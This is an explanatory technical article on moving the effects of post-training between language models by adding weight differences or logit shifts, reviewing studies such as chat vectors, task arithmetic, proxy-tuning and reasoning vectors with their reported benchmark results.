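# Transferring post-training effects between language models through weight and logit differences

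## Base models, post-training and the two kinds of difference

Developers build a large language model, a program that predicts text, in two phases. During pretraining, they train it on trillions of words to predict each next piece of text from the pieces before, which produces a base model. During post-training, they train it further, on far less material, until it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests and, in recent models, reasons at length before answering. Anyone who has the model from before and after post-training can compute the change by subtraction, and researchers have learned to add that change to other models that never went through the training. Some subtract the models' weights, which are the numbers inside them, and others subtract their logits, which are the scores they output.

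### How a model continues a text

The numbers inside a model are its weights. Training sets them, and there are a great many: 7 billion in the smaller Llama models discussed below, 405 billion in the largest. They sit in tables whose shapes depend on the model's architecture. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. From the tokens so far, it computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can have any size and either sign, so a function named softmax converts them to probabilities:

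probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here z is the list of logits. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits affect the result. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

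A base model treats a question as text to continue. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) prompts two models with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same base model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Smaller base models can do worse. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 13B was asked which famous actors had started on Broadway, and it repeated the question as the title of a Yahoo Answers page until it reached the output limit.

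In these cases the base model is doing what it was trained to do, since web pages do continue that way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

### Post-training and what it costs

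Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but changes the training text to prompts paired with good answers. From these examples, the model learns the format of question and reply.

Preference optimization trains a language model using judgments of whole answers. People or other models compare two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these judgments, have the language model write many answers, and adjust it toward the ones that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the compared pairs without a reward model.

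In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts mathematics problems or coding tasks and a program checks the results, so no judge of quality is needed. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers rely on this stage for models that reason step by step.

Post-training can have a large effect with a modest amount of data. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues post-trained GPT-3 with about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Their labelers preferred the answers of a post-trained version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Post-training can still take substantial computing. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent recipe of supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable answers.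 Its reasoning model with 32 billion weights took about 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of post-training on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Lambert expects post-training's share of computing to grow. Reinforcement learning took only about 5% of the computing behind the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, but by 2026 a single experiment on scaling it up could use 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

A developer who alters the base model, for instance by continuing pretraining on text in a new language, would ordinarily have to repeat post-training. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this by adding Llama 2's weight difference to a version of the model adapted to Traditional Chinese. The practical question behind the subject is whether developers can reuse one model's post-training on another.

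### The weight difference

Write W for the weights of a base model, W′ for its weights after post-training, and V for the weights of some other model. The pair W and W′ is the donor and V is the recipient. The transfer is then

Δ = W′ − W

new weights = V + αΔ

where Δ is the weight difference and α is the strength. Each number in Δ goes to the weight in the same position in V. Suppose a model had three weights, and post-training moved them from (0.50, −0.20, 0.10) to (0.53, −0.20, 0.04). The weight difference is (0.03, 0, −0.06). Adding it at a strength of 1 to a recipient with weights (0.48, −0.15, 0.12) gives (0.51, −0.15, 0.06). At a strength of 0.5 the result is (0.495, −0.15, 0.09).

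*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the effects of post-training as "fully reflected" in this difference. That is true by construction, because adding Δ to W at full strength gives exactly the post-trained model. But the changes in Δ arose alongside the particular weights in W, and V has different weights, so experiments are needed to show whether Δ has the same effect when added to V.

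The addition requires tables of the same shape, and therefore a shared architecture. It also requires all three sets of weights as files, which rules out models that companies offer only through an online service. Some open models are ruled out too. Qwen 3 32B, as Ettinger and colleagues note, has no public base model, so outsiders have nothing to subtract. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B among the models with public checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) after each stage of post-training. With those, a researcher can subtract the checkpoint before a stage from the one after it to isolate how that stage, such as DPO, changed the weights.

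### The logit shift

A logit shift leaves every weight alone. Run a tuned model and its untuned counterpart on the same text, and subtract the untuned model's logits, z⁻, from the tuned model's, z⁺. Then add the result to the recipient's logits, z, before the softmax:

new probabilities = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

The software repeats this for every token it generates. Take the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and three candidate next tokens: "Paris", "Lyon", and "What", which would begin another question. A small untuned model gives them logits of (1, 1, 3), and its tuned version gives (3, 3, 1), so the shift is (+2, +2, −2). A large base model starts from (3, 0, 4), which gives "What" a 72% chance and "Paris" 27%. Adding the shift at a strength of 1 gives (5, 2, 2), and "Paris" rises to 91%. Each small model gives "Paris" and "Lyon" the same logit, so the shift raises both answers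 equally and lowers "What". "Paris" ends up ahead of "Lyon" because the large base model already gave it a higher logit.

In terms of probabilities, the method multiplies each token's probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the token's probabilities under the tuned and untuned models.

Because the method combines only the models' outputs, the recipient may differ from the donor in size and architecture. The two need the same vocabulary, or a usable mapping between their vocabularies, so that each shift applies to the matching token. The recipient's weights can stay private, but its operator has to reveal next-token scores, and commercial services reveal few. For GPT-3.5, Liu, Han and colleagues could see only the top five log probabilities, and the service would not continue a partial answer. They could therefore test only multiple-choice questions,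 which can be answered with one token.

The two methods also differ in the memory and computation they need at run time. Adding a weight difference is a one-time step that produces a single model, no larger or slower than before. A logit shift requires keeping three models in memory and running all of them for every token. Liu, Han and colleagues found that steering a 13B recipient with a pair of 7B Llama 2 models took about 2.4 times the usual running time. With a 70B recipient, it took about 1.5 times as long as usual, because the small pair adds proportionally less work. Their pilot version, which ran the three models in parallel on three GPUs, was close to normal speed but needed the extra hardware. However, the operator of a logit shift can change its strength from one request to the next without making a new copy of the model.

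### Where the arithmetic came from

Logit arithmetic is the slightly older idea. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used it to keep GPT-2 Large from producing toxic text. They fine-tuned an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 toxic internet comments and an "expert" on 1.4 million harmless ones. They then subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's and added twice the difference to the original model's logits. They sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 innocuous prompts, and the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 52% to 13%. The text also became somewhat less fluent. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly another language model predicts it, rose from 25 to 32. Experts built on the much smaller GPT-2 Small reduced toxicity just as much, with a perplexity of 38. The method also worked on a version of GPT-3 for which OpenAI's interface showed only the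 top 100 log probabilities.

Both models in that difference had been fine-tuned. The logit shift defined above replaces the anti-expert with an untuned model. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) did this before proxy-tuning (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024).

In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) used two models that differed in size rather than in training. They subtracted the log probabilities of a small model, such as OPT-125M, from those of a larger model in the same family, such as OPT-13B. They reasoned that repetition and drift are worse in small models, so subtraction would suppress them. In one example, the large model favored repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" and gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. Subtraction moved "1961" ahead of both.

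Plain subtraction can also fail badly by favoring very unlikely tokens, a risk with any logit shift. The nonsense token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one. Both are negligible, but the first is nearly 40,000 times the second, so the token got the highest score. Li and colleagues therefore allowed only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model. With this restriction, human raters preferred contrastive decoding for coherence 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, a standard way of drawing tokens at random. DExperts similarly discards the recipient's unlikely tokens before adding the shift.

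Liu, Han and colleagues point out a regrouping of terms that connects the two lines of work. At a strength of 1, z + (z⁺ − z⁻) equals z⁺ + (z − z⁻), which is a small tuned model plus the difference between a large and a small base model. In the toy case, (3, 3, 1) plus (2, −1, 1) again gives (5, 2, 2). The result can equally be described as a large model with some of the effects of tuning added or as a small tuned model with some of the effects of scale added.

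Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) did the corresponding work on weights in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They called the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its pretrained starting point a task vector, and tried both adding and subtracting such vectors. To test subtraction, or negation, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments until 57% of its output was toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same magnitude changed neither number. This is probably the most important control in the paper, because it shows that the effect depended on the direction of the difference, not just its size. Training the model directly away from toxic comments also removed the toxicity, but it ruined the model, raising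 perplexity above ten billion. According to *Task Vector Bases* (2025), later researchers have also used negation against social bias and hallucination.

Ilharco and colleagues tested addition mostly on image classifiers. Adding the task vectors for two tasks to one model kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two models fine-tuned separately, and adding the vectors for all eight tasks kept 91.2%. Vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles to one another, and the researchers suspected that this was why the tasks interfered so little.

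Another experiment in the same paper comes closest to transferring post-training between models. The aim was to classify sentiment in Yelp reviews using sentiment labels only from Amazon reviews. The method started with the task vector for Amazon sentiment, added the task vector from plain-text training on Yelp, and subtracted the one from plain-text training on Amazon. With T5-base, the resulting model scored 93.0% on Yelp, compared with 92.3% for training on Amazon labels alone and 93.4% for training on real Yelp labels. Arithmetic had transferred a skill from one domain to another, although the two domains were close. The tasks were narrow, the models were small, and all the models in each experiment descended from the same pretrained weights, so the results left open whether anything as broad as post-training would transfer in the same way.

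### Share of gap recovered

The Yelp figures also show how later researchers keep score. The share of gap recovered is the recipient's gain from the transfer, divided by the gain that its own post-training would have given:

share = (score after transfer − score before) / (score after own post-training − score before)

For Yelp this is 0.7 points out of a possible 1.1, or 64%. A share of 0% means the transfer had no effect, and 100% means it matched the real training. The share can also be below 0% or above 100%.

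Liu, Han and colleagues use "gap closed" to mean how much of the gap in score between a base model and its post-trained version a transfer recovers. They reported averages over five tests of 91.1% for Llama 2 13B and 88.1% for Llama 2 70B, but the 70B results varied widely between tests. On grade-school arithmetic problems, the 70B base model scored 9.6%, the version with the logit shift 32.0% and Meta's own post-trained version 51.8%, so the shift closed only 53% of the gap. On open-ended questions that invite common misconceptions, the same transfer closed 121%.

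High shares would be useful to developers whatever the explanation. They also bear on the scientific question of whether post-training is a separable part of a model that can be moved to another model, or a change that depends on the particular weights it was applied to. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, on which post-training mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has. If that is right, a fairly simple change might well work in many models. But Lambert expects the view to hold only for light post-training, and not for frontier models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Evidence from the chat models of 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to the reasoning models that followed.

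## Adding a weight difference to a related base model

*Reasoning Vectors* (Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem, 2025) reports that adding a weight difference takes seconds once the files are on disk. Most of the effort goes into choosing which three sets of weights to combine, making sure they are compatible, and testing the resulting model.

### The procedure

The user first picks a recipient whose existing training they want to keep, such as a newer base model or a model with continued pretraining in another language. They then pick a donor, ideally from the same lineage, whose training they want to add. This may be a developer's whole post-training, a specialist's fine-tuning or a single stage of training. The choice of models is often limited. Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, wanted to give a Japanese model the reasoning ability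 of a mainstream one, but could obtain only one set of three models that shared an architecture.

Next, the user checks that the models match. *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, requires the same number of layers, the same dimensions and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens and gives each token a number. The tokenizer matters because the embedding table at the model's input and the output layer that computes the logits each have one row of weights per token. Suppose row 5,000 belongs to "river" in the donor and to a Chinese character in the recipient. The addition would change the character's weights by an amount meant for "river", and if the tables were the same size, the software would give no warning.

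Developers who adapt a model to a new language often enlarge its vocabulary, so its embedding table and output layer no longer match the original model's in size. Huang and colleagues met this problem with Breeze, a Traditional Chinese model built on Mistral 7B. They left those two parts unchanged and added the weight difference, scaled by 0.5, to all the other weights.

The user needs to subtract the exact model from which the donor's training began, and model names can be misleading. DeepSeek released two Llama models trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Cao and colleagues note that the 8B version started from the Llama 3.1 base model, but the 70B version started from Llama 3.3 Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. Subtracting a base model from the 70B version would therefore capture Meta's post-training along with DeepSeek's. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with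 Contrastive Decoding* (2026) notes that the weight difference is typically small compared with the weights themselves.

The user chooses how strongly to add the difference, usually trying a strength of 1 first. The user can also add several differences at once, or restrict the addition to certain layers by multiplying the difference by a mask of ones and zeros. Zbeeb and colleagues allow for such a mask in their formula, but found that the full difference worked well.

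The last step is to test the combined model carefully, because there was no training run in which a rising loss might have revealed a problem. The tests should cover the skill the donor was meant to supply, the knowledge the recipient was meant to keep, and basic behaviour such as which language the model replies in. Anyone comparing several strengths should choose among them using different questions from those used for the final score. Oguchi and colleagues did not have enough questions to do this and list it as a limitation. A user with data and computing power can then train the combined model further. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) found that this usually gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning the base model directly, in experiments on checkpoints of OLMo 2.

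### Chat vectors

Huang and colleagues named the difference between the weights of Llama 2 Chat and Llama 2 the chat vector. They made their main recipient model by further pretraining Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the vector to it at full strength. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same Chinese model on about 80,000 prompts and responses written by GPT-4. They asked the models 80 varied questions, translated into Chinese, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 0 to 10, with GPT-4's own answers counting as a 10.

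The model with the chat vector scored 7.03 and the fine-tuned model 6.13. Fine-tuning first and then adding the vector gave 7.37. Llama 2 Chat, when given the Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning, scored 6.46, apparently because the later training removed some of its chat ability. In one sample conversation, this model failed to follow an instruction from an earlier turn. The model with both fine-tuning and the vector followed it, even though the fine-tuning data contained only single-turn conversations.

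The order reversed on Chinese-LLaMA 13B, an existing model with its own fine-tuned version, where fine-tuning scored 7.58 and the vector 7.07. Combining them again did best, at 7.86. The vector scored about the same on both models, but fine-tuning scored almost a point and a half higher on this one, so which method did better depended largely on the quality of the available fine-tuning.

The vector had a clearer advantage in preserving English. In a 7B version of the experiment, fine-tuning on Chinese reduced the score on English questions to 1.64, against 7.04 with the vector and 7.91 for the original Llama 2 Chat. Huang and colleagues also concluded that the vector preserved knowledge, but their evidence is weak because the models scored between 25.9% and 27.3% on a four-option test of school and professional subjects in Traditional Chinese, where guessing would give 25%.

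To measure toxicity, they translated about 2,200 prompts from English web text, including about 1,200 of the most toxic in the collection, and automatically scored the models' continuations from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.16 after continued pretraining, 0.09 after fine-tuning, and 0.07 with the vector. The vector cut the share of continuations scoring 0.5 or higher to an eighth of its level after continued pretraining, while fine-tuning halved it.

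A separate test used 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven risk categories, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. On prompts about insults, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers 66.0% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the model with the vector and 7.5% for the model with both fine-tuning and the vector. On prompts about crime, the rate was 37.5% with fine-tuning and 8.0% with the vector. The vector did slightly worse on physical harm, with a rate of 5.5% compared with 1.5% for fine-tuning.

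However, many of the replies were in English. With the vector, the researchers' own Chinese model answered only 62.6% of the safety prompts in Chinese, and Chinese-LLaMA answered 20.9%. The low rates of unsafe answers therefore come partly from replies that many Chinese-speaking users could not use. The quality scores have the same weakness, since GPT-4 gave Chinese-LLaMA a score of 7.07 even though about a third of its answers were in the wrong language.

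Halving the vector's strength made Chinese-LLaMA reply in Chinese again almost every time, but its quality score fell to 4.61 and its rate of unsafe answers on insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. The best remedy was to fine-tune in Chinese before adding the vector at half strength. The resulting model always replied in Chinese, scored 7.89 and gave almost no unsafe answers, but it required the Chinese fine-tuning data that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

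The approach worked with other models too. Chat vectors from two community versions of Llama 2 scored 6.85 and 7.28 on the Traditional Chinese model. Breeze scored 7.77 with a vector from Mistral's instruction-tuned model, compared with 7.34 for its developer's own instruction-tuned version. A Korean Llama 2 scored 6.08 with the vector and 4.15 after fine-tuning. All these scores came from GPT-4, and Huang and colleagues ran no human evaluation. Meta had not released its post-training data, so they could not repeat that training on the Chinese model, and the share of the gap that the chat vector recovered cannot be calculated.

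### From one Llama version to the next

Meta released both base and post-trained weights for Llama 3.0 and 3.1, which made that calculation possible. Lin and colleagues transferred post-training between the 8B versions in both directions. They call the transfer from older to newer recycling and the reverse backporting. They used tests of grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), school science (ARC Challenge), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and following explicit instructions (IFEval). The table gives the scores as percentages.

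| Test | 3.1 base | 3.1 base + 3.0 difference | 3.1 Instruct | 3.0 base | 3.0 base + 3.1 difference | 3.0 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 55.6 | 82.8 | 81.1 |
| MATH | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 17.3 | 44.7 | 28.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 83.0 | 82.4 |
| GPQA | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 22.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 |
| MMLU | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 64.9 |
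| IFEval | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 34.5 | 76.6 | 76.6 |

Instruction following transferred fully in both directions. Recycling recovered 106% of the gap on IFEval, and backporting recovered 100%. The mathematics results varied more. Recycling recovered 78% of the gap on GSM8K but only 34% on MATH, while backporting recovered 238% on MATH.

Llama 3.1 with the older difference scored 29.9% on MATH, close to the 28.8% scored by the older Instruct model that supplied the difference. On MMLU the two were also almost equal, at 65.1% and 64.9%, which left the recycled model slightly below its own base model. Backporting did so well on MATH because Llama 3.1's post-training was much stronger in mathematics, and most of that advantage transferred with the difference. On these tests, the result depended more on the source of the post-training than on the base model. The two base models had nearly equal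 scores, however, so the experiment does not measure how much a substantially better base model would add.

Cao and colleagues independently recycled the Llama 3.0 difference at 8B and 70B and evaluated the resulting models on twelve tests. They report that the recycled 70B model reached about 95% of the average performance of Llama 3.1 Instruct. That figure is a ratio of scores, so it includes whatever the base model could already do. On the eleven tests with reported base scores, the recycled model recovered about 88% of the gap between the base model and Llama 3.1 Instruct at 70B, and 80% at 8B. These shares may still overstate the method's effect. The 70B base model scored 1.3% on GSM8K while the 8B base model scored 50.0%, which suggests that the larger model failed to give its answers in the expected form and that much of the gap came from formatting.

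Averaged over the same twelve tests, the old 70B Instruct model also scores about 95% as high as the new one, so the recycled model performed essentially the same as the old model despite having the new base weights. Cao and colleagues suggest that part of the remaining 5% gap is due to Llama 3.1's more thorough post-training. The tool-use tests support this, since recycling could not supply skills that Meta had taught only in the later round. On API-Bank, which tests whether a model can call outside software correctly, the 8B models scored 48.9% for the old Instruct version, 51.9% after recycling and 82.1% for the new Instruct version.

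An ordinary upgrade of this kind gave little benefit to a developer who already had the old post-trained model. The method is more useful when the donor or recipient has something the standard models lack, such as knowledge of a language or a professional field.

### Carrying over a specialty

Besides the general upgrade, Cao and colleagues describe three uses for the method. A specialist could move fine-tuning for a particular field to a new base model. A developer could combine that fine-tuning with the new model's general post-training. A company could continue pretraining on its own documents and then add chat abilities.

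Cao and colleagues tested the transfer of specialist fine-tuning with Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, an existing medical model fine-tuned from Llama 3.0. It averaged 93.0% over six medical and biological subjects, against 77.5% for Meta's Llama 3.0 Instruct. They subtracted the Llama 3.0 base model's weights from the medical model's and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. The resulting model averaged 89.8%, keeping about four-fifths of the medical model's lead over Llama 3.0 Instruct. Its IFEval score was 75.4%, up from 52.3%.

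Cao and colleagues then combined half of the medical difference with half of Llama 3.1's general post-training difference. General skills improved, with MATH rising from 24.4% to 40.8% and IFEval to 82.3%. The medical average fell to 84.1%, a loss of more than half of the original lead. They did not tune the proportions, so others might balance medical and general skills better.

Lin and colleagues applied the same idea to languages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B Instruct separately on 14,000 to 17,000 examples in Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added each resulting weight difference to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The recipient was already post-trained, and the difference contained only the language training. The table shows percentage scores on a translated version of MMLU.

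| Model | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 23.1 | 23.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct, fine-tuned in the language | 30.8 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 27.6 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct + language difference | 32.3 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

Adding the weight difference raised Llama 3.1's score by 4.7 points in Malagasy and 15.5 in Turkish. It slightly lowered the score in Sinhala, because Llama 3.1 already outscored the older fine-tuned model. Lin and colleagues conclude that reusing the difference helps as long as the older fine-tuned model still outscores the newer general model. With the difference added, Llama 3.1 scored 1.5 points higher than the older fine-tuned model in Malagasy and no higher in Turkish. Lin and colleagues did not report how Llama 3.1 would score after the same fine-tuning, which is the comparison a developer who has the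 data would most want. Several of the scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The Meta study's most striking headline result comes from its test of continued pretraining. Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 base models on a single invented document, a biography of a neuroscientist called Dr. Fantasy, which they describe as a new domain. They then added the post-training difference. On a 60-question test about the document, the 8B and 70B models both answered 76.7% correctly, while the ordinary Instruct models scored zero. The ordinary models could not have known the answers, so their scores are a check that the facts were new.

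The experiment shows that a model can learn facts from plain text and still state them in conversation after the weight difference is added. It shows much less about real continued pretraining, because the 8B model trained for only 125 steps on short passages. That is about half a million tokens at most, or roughly one six-thousandth of what Huang and colleagues used for Traditional Chinese, so the model's weights are unlikely to have moved far from the original base model's.

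Some abilities still got worse. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions, the 8B model scored 56.5%, compared with 67.9% for Llama 3.1 Instruct, and the 70B model scored 71.3%, compared with 75.7%. The 8B model also lost 9 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 7 points on arithmetic in several languages. General knowledge and instruction following stayed about the same or improved slightly. Possible causes, according to Cao and colleagues, include imperfect transfer, variation in the evaluation and the lack of a final stage in their pretraining. Function calls require exact names and formats, so small disturbances might do more harm there than in ordinary prose, but Cao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

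### Differences produced by reinforcement learning

Most of the donors so far were chat models, whose post-training mixed several methods. Lin and colleagues tested post-training stage by stage with Tülu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1. It has public checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They subtracted the Llama 3.1 base model from each checkpoint and added each difference to the Llama 3.0 base model. Llama 3.0 scored 55.6% on GSM8K without any addition, 71.8% with the difference from the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint, 81.1% with the difference from the DPO checkpoint, and 85.1% with the difference from the reinforcement learning checkpoint.

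In the last step, reinforcement learning raised the donor Tülu 3 by 3.8 points on GSM8K, and including this step in the difference raised the recipient by 4.0. On MATH, the donor gained 1.0 point and the recipient lost 0.5. A later version, Tülu 3.1, used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. Adding its weight difference to Llama 3.0 gave 85.8% on GSM8K and 82.6% on IFEval, both higher than Meta's own Llama 3.0 Instruct. Each of these differences also includes all the earlier stages, and supervised fine-tuning and DPO account for most of the improvement.

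Zbeeb and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They took two public versions of Qwen2.5, one trained with supervised fine-tuning on the GSM8K training problems and the other with GRPO on the same problems, and subtracted the first model's weights from the second's. Because both models had seen the same problems, the subtraction should cancel what they had learned about the problems and leave the effect of the training method. Zbeeb and colleagues added this difference, which they call a reasoning vector, at full strength to the official Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They also tested the combined models with the instruction "Think step by step" before each question.

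| Test | 1.5B Instruct | + vector | + vector and prompt | 7B Instruct | + vector | + vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 51.2 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 71.3 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| SciQ | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BigBenchHard | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

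Zbeeb and colleagues emphasize gains of about 5 points on GSM8K, but those include the effect of the prompt. The vector alone added 2.6 points at 1.5B and 3.6 at 7B. They did not report results for the original Instruct models with the same prompt, so the prompt may account for much of the remaining gain. Each figure also comes from a single run. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points means fewer than four more problems solved.

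The low starting scores are another reason for caution. The 7B model's 55.3% on GSM8K is far below the 84% to 87% that Cao and colleagues and Lin and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The 1.5B model started at the level of guessing on SciQ, a science test with four options per question. If the test setup made the models score below their actual ability, part of the improvement may be better formatting. That could also explain the largest gain, 10.2 points for the 1.5B model on the logic and tracking puzzles of BigBenchHard, where the 7B model gained only 0.9.

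Two further experiments provide some evidence that the vector affects reasoning. The 1.5B model kept a lead of 2.6 to 3.7 points when Zbeeb and colleagues made the arithmetic problems harder, added irrelevant numbers and typing errors, or shuffled the sentences. A vector from training on programming also raised the GSM8K score by 2.1 points, so the benefit extended beyond the kind of problem used in training.

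They rely more on the result of subtracting the vector, which lowered the GSM8K score from 45.1% to 33.4%. But a large enough change to a model's weights, in almost any direction, will harm the model, and they did not test a random vector of the same size. Ilharco and colleagues included that control in their work on toxic text, and it would have made this result much easier to interpret.

It is also unclear what the vector contains. Zbeeb and colleagues say in one place that the GRPO model was trained further after supervised fine-tuning, and in another that the two models were trained separately from the same start. If GRPO followed the fine-tuning, the vector contains only the effects of reinforcement learning. If the models were trained separately, adding the vector also subtracts the effects of supervised fine-tuning, and that subtraction might itself help a model that never needed them.

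### Use in Japanese models

In early 2025, when reasoning models were still new and Japanese data for training them was scarce, some developers used weight differences to add reasoning to Japanese models. Oguchi and colleagues used s1-32B, which had learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 worked solutions. They subtracted the weights of the Qwen model it was trained from and added the difference to EZO, a Japanese model with the same architecture. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, EZO went from 4 correct answers to 10 in Japanese and from 7 to 16 in English. s1-32B itself got 9 correct in Japanese and 14 in English.

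The relative gains are large, but they come from one run on one small exam, and the grading was lenient. A response counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. Reasoning models write long responses that mention many numbers, so they had more chances than the original EZO to be marked correct. Oguchi and colleagues call the grading rule a temporary solution.

Two companies used the method in models they released. rinna's *QwQ Bakeneko 32B* is a Japanese reasoning model based on Qwen2.5 32B. The company continued Qwen's pretraining in Japanese, added a chat vector and finished with preference optimization. It released the model in March 2025, a month after releasing the Japanese base model.

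*Qwen2.5-32B/7Bの日本語継続事前学習* (continued pretraining of Qwen2.5 in Japanese; 大谷, 服部 and colleagues at ABEJA, 2025) describes continued pretraining of models that Alibaba had already post-trained, using about 100 billion tokens of mixed Japanese and English. ABEJA then used a chat vector to improve instruction following. The resulting 32B model scored 8.294 on a Japanese conversation test and beat Alibaba's 72B Instruct model overall across the benchmarks ABEJA used. The vector's own contribution is unclear because these scores reflect the whole training process, and most of the computing went into the continued pretraining. The project record kept by NEDO, a Japanese government agency, lists the 32B and 7B models as publicly released and describes plans to offer them to ABEJA's business customers.

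大谷 and colleagues also found Chinese text mixed into the Japanese replies. They suspect that either the chat vector or the data Alibaba used to train the original models caused this. The unwanted language in the Llama 2 experiments was English, and Chinese is the main language of Qwen's developer. A difference computed from a donor that mostly uses one language can apparently transfer a tendency to use that language along with the ability to chat.

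## Checking whether donor and recipient are close enough

A weight difference that improves one model can harm another. In an experiment on checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, a difference from mathematics training raised one checkpoint's GSM8K score from 24.4% to 32.0% but cut a later checkpoint's score from 65.5% to 19.6%. The donor and both recipients had the same architecture and tokenizer and came from the same pretraining run, so these similarities were not enough to ensure a successful transfer.

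### Why a difference might work in another model

Let f(θ) stand for the logits that a model with weights θ gives on some text. For a small change Δ in the weights,

f(θ + Δ) ≈ f(θ) + J(θ)Δ

Each entry of the Jacobian, J(θ), is the rate at which one logit changes as one weight increases. Multiplying J(θ) by Δ adds up the effects of all the weight changes on each logit. The approximation is called first-order because it treats every effect as proportional to the weight change. It ignores how changing one weight also alters the model's sensitivity to the others.

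For a donor with base weights W and a recipient with weights V, adding the weight difference Δ changes the donor's logits by about J(W)Δ and the recipient's by about J(V)Δ. The transfer should work if these changes are similar on the relevant texts and Δ is small enough for the approximation to hold in both models. The recipient's weights and outputs can otherwise differ from the donor's.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its output is a × b. Its sensitivity is b to changes in a, and a to changes in b. A donor at (2, 1) outputs 2. The approximation predicts that adding a weight difference of (0.1, 0.2) will raise this by 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5, and the exact rise is 0.52. A recipient at (2.2, 0.9) has similar sensitivities, and its output rises by 0.55. Another recipient, at (−2, −1), also outputs 2, so comparing outputs would not distinguish it from the donor. But the same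 difference lowers its output by 0.48, because both of its sensitivities have the opposite sign.

The weights of a large network can be rearranged in many ways without changing its behavior, for example by reordering neurons, so two models that behave alike may need different weight changes to learn the same thing. Shared lineage helps because the recipient starts with the same arrangement as the donor and may keep most of it through further training.

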